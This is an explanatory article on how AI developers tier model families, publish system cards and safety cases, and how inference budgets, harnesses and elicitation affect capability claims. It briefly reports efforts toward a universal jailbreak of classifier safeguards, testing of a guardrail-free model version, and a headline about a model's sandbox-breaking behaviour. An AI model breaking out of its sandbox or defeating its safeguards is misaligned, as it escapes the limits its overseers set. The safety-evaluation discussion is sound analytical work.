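# Publishing Capability Reports and Safety Cases Before Releasing Tiers of an AI Model Family

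## What are model tiers, capability reports and safety cases?

Companies that build large AI models now sell them in families. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer several models under a common name or generation. Some are for long and difficult work, some for quick and cheap answers, and a few only for customers whom the company has vetted. One member of such a family is a *tier*. (The word refers here to a product, never to a level of danger.)

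Two documents can accompany a tier. A *capability report* publicly describes what the model can do, including dangerous things, and how its developer tested it. The term covers the "system cards" that OpenAI and Anthropic publish and Google's "model cards". A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that releasing the model in a stated way is safe enough. Publishing both documents before a tier goes into use is a standard for comparing developers, and a given developer may not meet it.

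### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer adjusts during training. Running the trained model to answer a request is called *inference*. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Customers who build software on a model pay for each token they send or receive, as IBTimes UK explains in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

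Many of those tokens never appear in the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training its models to produce a long internal "chain of thought" before answering, in which they try different strategies and catch mistakes. A longer chain takes more computation, as does running several attempts in parallel or letting the model use tools such as a search engine for hours. The computation a model may use on one task is its *inference budget*.

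A test score therefore applies to a model at a particular budget. Anthropic notes under the benchmark table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that each model ran at its highest available setting except where marked.

### Three ways in which tiers differ

Two tiers may have different weights, as a large model and a small one do. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a capable lower-cost option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In September 2026 OpenAI gave the top model of its GPT-6 generation a new name, Astra, and soon added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The newest pair dates from November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

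These descriptions cover cost, speed and purpose, but don't give the size of each model. The technology site TecAdmin provides a clue about the weights in its comparison of the November releases, which lists a knowledge cutoff of 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1 June 2026 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Models with different cutoffs very probably came from different training runs.

Google's current family, Gemini 4, is harder to interpret. Its four members are Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and Google describes Argon and Carbon with the same sentence in its list of models. TecAdmin characterises Carbon as the most capable reasoner of the four and Argon as a frontier model that uses fewer tokens. These descriptions would fit either two separately trained models or one model run in two ways, and Google does not specify which in its list.

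Tiers can also share their weights and differ in inference budget, usually through an *effort setting* that changes how many tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to that family's system card, reports that ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers received a slider for GPT-5.6 Sol's effort setting in August 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol each have five settings, from "low" to "max". Claude Fable 5.2 starts at "high", and customers cannot switch its reasoning off.

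Developers mostly sell these settings as options within a product rather than naming each one separately. The distinction matters less for anyone assessing danger, because a person who wants to misuse a model can choose the highest setting available. A high setting can also make the ranking within a family less clear. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, when both ran at their maximum settings. This is only one benchmark result, reported by the developer, but it is reason enough not to assume that a smaller tier is harmless.

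Finally, two tiers can share the same weights but have different *safeguards*, the measures that limit harmful use of a model. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests or vet customers before giving them access. It can also run *classifiers*, which Anthropic described in its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Unlike refusal training, vetting and classifiers don't change the weights, so a developer can use them to turn one trained model into two products.

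Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos tiers as "the same underlying model". Fable is on general sale, with classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity work, such as writing code to exploit a vulnerability, and most biology research. In Anthropic's own apps, older models answer the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Organisations apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. Claude Enterprise customers can also use it through a code-scanning product without joining the cybersecurity programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

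Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 hardly differ on most work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. They differ more in cybersecurity. When Anthropic ran offensive hacking tests on the earlier Fable 5 with its classifiers set to block, the model made no progress on them.

Those tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers, and the gap between the two tiers depends on such attempts failing. Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no "universal jailbreak", a general method for defeating the safeguards. It also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a brief initial session. Anthropic said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible.

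Safeguards of this kind also complicate measurement, because people who buy access to Fable get some of their answers from other models. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks. Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model.

A model can have more than two such tiers. In June Anthropic announced a version of Fable 5 for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. Google offers cybersecurity versions of Argon, Carbon and Neon only to approved customers, but does not state in its short descriptions whether these versions have the same weights as the public models.

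The main tiers on sale in late November 2026 are these:

| Tier | Developer's description | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Frontier model for the hardest projects | Several ChatGPT plans; software developers |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Efficient model for everyday work | Several ChatGPT plans; software developers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Frontier model for deep work on complex tasks | General |
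| Gemini 4 Argon | Same description as Carbon | General |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Coding and multi-step reasoning with little delay | General |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Speed and efficiency in everyday coding and agent work | General |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Most capable generally available Claude model for technical fields | General |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Same underlying model as Fable, with fewer safeguards | Mainly verified organisations |

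### Thresholds and stages of deployment

A developer needs a rule for when a model requires stronger safeguards. Several developers have written such rules into a *safety framework*, a published policy that covers all their most advanced models. These policies centre on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous capability, set in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has thresholds named High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this threshold, which meant stronger safeguards during development and before release.

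Tiers of one family can fall on the same side of a threshold and still get different safeguards. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and found that none reached High in AI self-improvement, but it adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities.

"Release" is a loose word for something that usually happens in stages. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and on that definition a company can deploy a model without selling it to anyone:

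- *Internal deployment* is the developer's own use of a model for practical work. Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether it behaves as its developer intends) and go through an initial period of restricted use.
- *Limited deployment* gives a model to selected outsiders. OpenAI began this way with GPT-5.6, as it explained in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026): at the US government's request, a small group of trusted partners had access first. For Mythos, limited deployment has so far been the permanent arrangement.
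- *General deployment* opens a model to the public or to any paying customer, as with Fable.

Whether a document appeared "before deployment" depends on whether deployment means internal use or public release. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it announced the release. Its employees had already been working with the model for some time.

### What a model can do, and why releasing it is acceptable

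A single test result can show how a capability report differs from a safety case. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that were already public, and the model rediscovered 89.6% of them. If a developer published a result like this with every detail another tester could want: the tools the model had, the number of attempts, the effort setting and the scores of earlier models, it would be a complete capability report on finding vulnerabilities.

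A reader would still have no idea why it was acceptable to sell the model. How much would a criminal gain from it beyond what existing software already offers? Would the classifiers stop somebody patient? If only vetted customers get access, how good is the vetting? Better testing of the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities would not answer any of this. The developer would have to make an argument, and in this example it has not made one. (The example is invented. Anthropic itself publishes a good deal about its safeguards alongside its scores.)

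A safety case supplies that argument. Buhl and colleagues say it must explain why the information it presents gives sufficient assurance, so it is more than a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices. They divide it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet to be safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

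An objective can be precise. In a sketch meant only as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as an annual probability of at least one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.

Safety cases still need capability reports, whose results serve as evidence. The simplest safety case argues that a model is too weak to cause catastrophic harm even if someone tries to use it that way, and only testing can support such a claim. But Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer who shows that a model is below the thresholds in its own safety framework must also show that those thresholds are set at the right level.

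The Fable and Mythos tiers have the same weights, so one set of tests can establish what the underlying model can do. The reasons for thinking each release acceptable differ, because Fable relies heavily on classifiers that must withstand use by the general public, while Mythos relies heavily on the choice of customers.

### From model cards to system cards

The documents that developers publish today grew out of a more modest proposal. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every machine-learning model should come with a "model card", a short document on its intended use, performance and limitations. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread of the idea partly to competition. Software developers had hundreds of models to choose from and needed reliable information to compare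 them, so providers who supplied it earned trust. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, now hosts more than two million, most of them with some documentation of this sort. Mitchell co-wrote both the 2019 proposal and this account of its spread, so the account comes from an advocate, but the spread itself is easy to see.

A model card in this sense helps people decide whether a model suits their purpose. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card" that dealt largely with the harm the model might do and the steps the company had taken to reduce it. The word "system" fits because the public uses the model together with the safeguards around it. Tests of the model alone can give very different results from tests of the whole system, and OpenAI still reports on the two separately in places. For GPT-6 Astra, it tested resistance to jailbreaks on the model alone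 and said that its production classifiers make harmful help much harder to obtain.

Developers have since begun to report much of their risk assessment in these cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on internal deployment, on biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, on safeguards, and on "threat modeling", the study of who might cause harm and how. Google still uses the older name, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model.

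Developers also now update cards after release and cover more than one model in a single card. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card several times in September 2026, once to correct health-benchmark scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. On 22 September it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Anthropic issued a single system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

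## Why do tiers differ in inference budget?

The cost of an answer depends on the model's size and the number of tokens it processes, and developers offer several combinations of the two. A model that fails a task with a dollar's worth of computation may succeed with a hundred dollars' worth.

### What one answer costs

Computer scientists count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. To produce a token, a model multiplies each weight it uses by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about 2 FLOP per weight. (Engineers usually call the weights "parameters" when they count them.)

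Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a routing component sends each token through a few blocks of weights, so the compute per token depends on the number of *active* parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish this number for their current models, but the French developer Mistral AI does. *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total parameters, 52 billion of them active. Each token therefore takes about 2 × 52 billion = 104 billion FLOP, a twentieth of what it would take if the model used all its weights.

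The estimate for a whole request multiplies this by the number of tokens and the number of attempts the model makes in parallel:

computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per attempt × attempts

With invented token counts and Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens, three ways of asking the same model the same question compare as follows:

| Request | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Computation (trillion FLOP) | Price of output |
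|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short direct answer | 500 | 1 | 52 | $0.001 |
| Long reasoning, then an answer | 20,000 | 1 | 2,080 | $0.04 |
| Eight such attempts in parallel | 20,000 | 8 | 16,640 | $0.34 |

The last request takes 320 times as much computation as the first.

This is a rough estimate. It leaves out the work of processing the input, although chips can handle many input tokens at once and Mistral charges a third as much for them as for output tokens. It also leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. OpenAI charged twice as much for input to GPT-6 Astra, and 1.5 times as much for output, once a request passed a certain length.

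List prices are an even rougher guide to computation. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 71 billion active parameters, according to TecAdmin, so it needs about 37% more computation per token than Mistral Large 4, but its output costs more than twice as much. An introductory offer makes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the stronger reasoner, cheaper per token than Gemini 4 Neon until 30 November 2026. Carbon's price doubles on 1 December, although the computation does not change.

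### Effort settings, parallel attempts and long runs

An effort setting changes how many tokens a model generates. OpenAI charges the same price per token at every reasoning level unless it notes otherwise, so a customer pays more at a higher setting only because the model generates more tokens.

That number can matter far more than the price per token. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same list prices, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Yet on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI put Astra's cost per task at about 5% of Fable's. If that figure is right, Fable used far more tokens. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI ran Astra at "xhigh", one step below its maximum setting, but ran Fable at its maximum.

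Each increase in reasoning usually helps less than the last. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known series of reasoning tests, connects each model's scores at different reasoning levels on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, and the lines typically flatten as thinking time increases.

With parallel attempts, a model answers the same question several times. It chooses each token partly at random, so it can approach the question differently each time. The developer's software then picks one answer, perhaps by running a test on each, taking a majority vote or asking another model to judge. Eight attempts cost eight times as much as one but need not take any longer, so this method suits customers who will pay more for a better answer but need it quickly.

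The cost of an agent run grows faster than its length. At each step, the agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and the software sends the model the whole transcript so far. In a hypothetical run of 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, the final transcript is 200,000 tokens long, but the model receives 10.1 million tokens in total because the software resends the earlier text at every step. At GPT-6.2 Astra's full input price, that would cost about $81.

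Developers avoid most of this cost by *caching*, or storing the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for cached input to GPT-6.2 Astra, so the input for this run would cost about $5.60. It would have cost $11.90 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, excluding a fee for writing to the cache. The headline price fell by 20% between the two models, but the input bill for a long run like this one fell by more than half.

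Agents also incur charges for the tools they use. In its published price list for the GPT-6 generation, OpenAI charged $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the tokens the model reads in the results.

### Small models and distillation

A developer can also reduce the compute needed for each token by using a model with fewer active parameters. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* describes a family of models with 3 billion to 675 billion parameters and suggests uses from "edge devices", such as phones, to large companies' workflows. A model with 3 billion parameters needs at most 6 billion FLOP per token.

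A small model trained in the ordinary way is weaker than a large one trained on the same data. *Distillation* makes up some of the difference. A large "teacher" model answers many questions, often with its reasoning written out, and the developer trains a small "student" model to produce the same text. In a more detailed version, the student also learns the probabilities the teacher assigned to tokens it did not output.

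Distillation takes compute once, then saves compute on every token the student serves in place of the teacher. Suppose a teacher the size of Mistral Large 4 writes 10 billion tokens of training text, which takes about 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training an existing small model with a tenth of the active parameters on this text takes another 0.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The student then saves about 94 billion FLOP per token, so the developer recovers the compute used for distillation after some 14 billion tokens, which isn't many for a widely used product. This hypothetical example assumes that the student is good enough for the work.

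Outsiders cannot easily tell which tiers were distilled. The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models* reports that when OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, it said it had trained them with methods similar to Astra's and attributed their low prices to "improvements in caching and inference". That account is compatible with either distillation or separate training from scratch.

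### Why developers sell several budgets

A developer has a limited number of chips at any given time, so computation used for one customer is unavailable to another. If every request went to the largest model at its highest setting, the developer could serve far fewer people, and most of them would be paying for reasoning they didn't need.

The difference is clearest in simple, high-volume work. Sorting a million customer messages by topic, with 500 tokens of input and 10 of output for each, would cost $4,400 with GPT-6.2 Astra. It would cost $55 with GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and the results might be much the same for a task this easy. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* makes this commercial case for cheap tiers, and its examples include large-scale document analysis and the classification of customer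 messages.

Customers also differ in how long they can wait. Someone chatting with an assistant wants an answer in seconds, while a company processing its archive overnight can wait until morning. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 at half price to customers who submit work in batches, and at double price in a fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly. Both use the same weights. Batch work can presumably run on chips that would otherwise be idle, and fewer customers probably share each chip in fast mode.

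Some products now combine tiers within one task. In Google's coding tool, Antigravity, Neon can act as an "orchestrator" that divides up a job and directs several copies of the cheaper Hydrogen model in parallel. The job's budget is the total across all the copies, and a customer would not be able to tell from either model's score alone how well the combination works.

### Four cheap attempts or one expensive one

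If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This formula lets readers compare a small tier with a large one at equal cost. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. If each attempt at a task uses 20,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, one Astra attempt costs $0.56 and one Sol attempt costs $0.14, so a customer can buy four Sol attempts for the price of one Astra attempt.

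Now suppose that Astra succeeds 30% of the time and Sol only 10%. (These rates are invented.) Four Sol attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%, slightly better than Astra's 30% for the same money. The result depends heavily on Sol's rate:

| Sol's chance on each attempt | At least one success in four |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 18.5% |
| 8.5% | about 30%, level with one Astra attempt |
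| 10% | 34.4% |
| 15% | 47.8% |

The assumption that Astra and Sol use the same number of tokens seems reasonable. Mynavi News reports that, with both models at their highest settings, Astra cost an average of $4.00 per task and Sol $1.01 on a broad index of benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That is almost exactly the ratio of their prices. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Sol cost about a fifth as much as Astra, which suggests that Sol used somewhat fewer tokens.

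The assumption that attempts are independent is harder to defend, because Sol's 10% might be an average over tasks of very different difficulty. If Sol solves half of them 20% of the time and the other half never, four attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% on the first half and zero on the second. The average is then 29.5%, which eliminates Sol's advantage. In the extreme case, Sol always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, so the rate stays at 10% however much the customer spends on extra attempts. For a given average, any variation in difficulty lowers the success rate of repeated attempts below the formula's result.

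The other assumption is that somebody can recognise a success. A programmer can run each attempt against a set of tests, and a person who wants to break into a computer usually knows when an exploit works. Investment memos have no comparable check, so a customer who has to pick one of four blindly has the same 10% chance of success as with a single attempt.

Even a fairly good test may not be enough. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers, and the customer stops at the first accepted answer. With up to four Sol attempts, the customer gets a correct answer 30.0% of the time, no more often than with a single Astra attempt, and a wrong answer that passed the test 27% of the time.

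People who can't check the work may care more about whether every attempt succeeds. AA-AnalystAgent tests work with real spreadsheets and reports, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of its questions correctly on all five independent attempts. If all the questions were equally hard, this would imply a success rate of 91% on each attempt, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. If Astra always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, the rate would be 62.5%. The true average is between these two rates. A benchmark that counts any success in five attempts can give the same model a very different score from one that requires all five to succeed.

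### What a larger budget bought on the Erdős problems

Most published comparisons of budgets use tasks that somebody has already solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, used 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can verify. This check is about as reliable as a check can be, so the formula's second assumption holds here.

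Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

An accident in this run shows how much a score can depend on the limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. The attempts that hit the limit had really spent between $545 and $572. Astra disproved a third conjecture, problem 1, at a true cost of $405, and the researchers left it out of the score. The same run therefore gives two solutions at $300 and three at about $550. (Astra's own budget display was wrong too, so it might have paced itself differently with accurate figures.)

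The researchers then made further attempts with the same model, larger budgets and various changes to its software. Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. Their list of what each solution cost makes it possible to work out how many attempts had succeeded by a given level of spending:

| Problem | By $100 | By $200 | By $300 | At any cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
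| 126 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

A tester who tried problem 126 with a limit of $100 would have concluded that Astra couldn't solve it, but with a limit of $300 would have concluded that it could solve it reliably. Luck also matters, since the same model's solutions to problem 74 ranged in cost from $47 to $271.

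These attempts weren't a controlled experiment, and Epoch AI says in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that they don't count as a benchmark score, because the budgets and software varied and some problems got more attempts than others. They can still help test the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems above, but in none of its 172 attempts on 56 others. If all 192 attempts had had the same chance of success, about 7%, one would have expected 12 or 13 of those 172 to succeed. The problems clearly differ in difficulty, and a few more attempts at a problem on which five have already failed would probably help much less than the formula predicts.

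The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much, and solved five. Some of the money went on solving the same problems again, though Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments.

Part of each budget also went on writing the proof in Lean, which can be far longer than a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem in 2026, its prose proof took 18 pages, and the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines of code. A model might therefore find the right idea for much less than $300 but use up the budget before formalising the proof.

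An AI system's failure to solve a problem at one inference budget is weak evidence that the problem is beyond AI. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them through a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A better model, a bigger budget, or both may explain this. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the number of attempts and the amount of computation used, and Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclosed little about how they obtained their best mathematical results.

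Other tests do have published limits. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies four runs per problem, each limited to a million output tokens, for a separate collection of unsolved problems. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, that allows up to $160 of output per problem.

In simulated cyberattacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, models also generally got further when they could use more tokens. A safety tester who sets a low token limit may therefore underestimate what a patient attacker could do.

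### The software around the model

A model's performance depends not only on the tokens and dollars spent but also on its *harness*, the software that passes it information, keeps its records and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Ordinary people can solve all of them.

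ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. Its Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses "compaction", which shortens the earlier part of a long conversation so the model can keep using it. Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

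| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. Most of the difference may be because the Provider Adapter keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so the model doesn't have to work out the same rules again from its notes.

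Maximum effort was also, unexpectedly, the cheapest setting in the Standard harness. This is probably because the cost depends on the number of moves as well as the thinking before each one, and a player who understands the game sooner needs fewer moves. A higher effort setting raises the tokens available for each decision, but it doesn't always raise the cost of the task.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also gained from retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI was explaining away a poor result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra two months later support its account.

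The right score to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and scores from the two harnesses can't be meaningfully compared. One widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that it printed this comparison. The Provider Adapter is more informative for estimating what a customer could get out of Astra, since OpenAI offers the adapter's features to developers who build on its models. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and better record-keeping might help less with messier work.

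### Falling prices

In a 2025 paper, *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. They attributed about a factor of three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. They also found that much of the progress at the frontier had come from models that cost more to run, so the best available result can become more expensive even as last year's best becomes cheap.

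The Artificial Analysis index shows both effects in the latest OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cost $6.24 per task. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its level, with a score of 57, for $1.01, a sixfold drop in eleven weeks. This comparison covers only one index and one developer. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at almost four times Sol's cost. Customers have little reason to pay the difference for routine work, but they have to pay it when Sol can't do the task.

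## How does a capability report reach its verdict?

A system card contains many scores, but a release decision depends on a few yes-or-no answers about capability thresholds. Anthropic gave such answers for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, using Opus 5.5 for comparison.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones, which requires a much more capable model.

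The CB-1 tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. A high score shows that a model knows much of what an experienced laboratory worker knows. The score is weak evidence about whether the model could help someone invent something new, so CB-2 needs a different kind of test.

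Another threshold concerns AI research itself. A model would reach it by fully automating Anthropic's research and development, or if the use of AI made the company's overall progress twice as fast for a sustained period. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards in his newsletter, thezvi, quotes Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.2 at length. Its main verdicts were these:

| Question | Anthropic's verdict in the November card |
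|---|---|
| Does the model reach CB-2? | No |
| Can it automate AI research, or has its use doubled the pace of progress? | No |
| Can it run cyber operations entirely alone, developing new attacks and adapting as it goes? | No |
| How great is the risk that the model itself behaves dangerously? | Low |

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can write that exploit, even if it fails on later attempts. Testers call this *rule-in* evidence. A developer that wants to place a model below a threshold needs *rule-out* evidence, which has to come from failures. These are harder to interpret, because a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too early.

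Suppose a model fails a task in all of *n* independent attempts. Its true chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

before so many failures in a row became surprising (here, less than 5% likely). For 100 attempts, that is 2.95%. An attacker who then made *k* attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of up to

1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*)

| Failed attempts by testers | Attempts by an attacker | Attacker's chance could be as high as |
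|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3% |

These are upper limits, and the real chance may be zero. But testers who count failures need far more attempts than the attacker they have in mind.

Failure at an easier task is more informative than success. A model that can't troubleshoot a routine laboratory procedure very probably can't help design a new pathogen, and testers can test the easier skill with a modest number of questions. This method stops working once models pass the easier tests.

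By November 2025, Anthropic's tests of AI research skill were all close to saturation, according to its card for Claude Opus 4.5. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk noted this in a thread that the LessWrong user wunan reposted. He thought the card contained very little evidence to rule out an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research.

Some cybersecurity tests now have the same problem. Mowshowitz considers ExploitBench essentially saturated by Mythos 5.2. On another test, ExploitGym, the model solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%. Some of the remaining tasks have no solution, so the model solved more than 39% of the solvable ones.

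### How hard the testers tried

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, and it begins with choosing which version to test. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a weapons test simply because it refuses, so testers also want a version without those restrictions.

When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without its guardrails. OpenAI also provided access to the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its coding harness. Even so, the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs, so two careful testers could have got different scores.

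For Mythos 5.2, METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version is better for a rule-out argument, because if it falls short of a threshold, the weaker one very probably does too.

Testers also choose an inference budget, which Anthropic states for some of its tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally described one test as having "a 1M token limit". Six days after the card's date, Anthropic corrected this to "an unlimited token budget". The correction matters because readers of the original wording could reasonably have supposed that the model might do better with more tokens.

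Anthropic also corrected an effort setting in the card for Fable 5. The card had listed "max" effort for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, which simulates running a vending-machine business, but that result came at "high" effort. Testers who use only the top setting can therefore miss a model's best performance.

These errors matter little to somebody comparing products but would matter a great deal in a claim that a model can't do something dangerous. If a developer reports a failure but not the token budget, readers can't tell whether the model stopped after ten thousand tokens or ten million. That difference can reverse the conclusion. Some of GPT-6 Astra's attempts on the Erdős problems, for example, succeeded only after $200 of spending. To rule a capability out, a developer has to report the tools, token limit, effort setting and number of attempts, and explain why an attacker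 with more resources couldn't do much better.

### The expert exercise in biology

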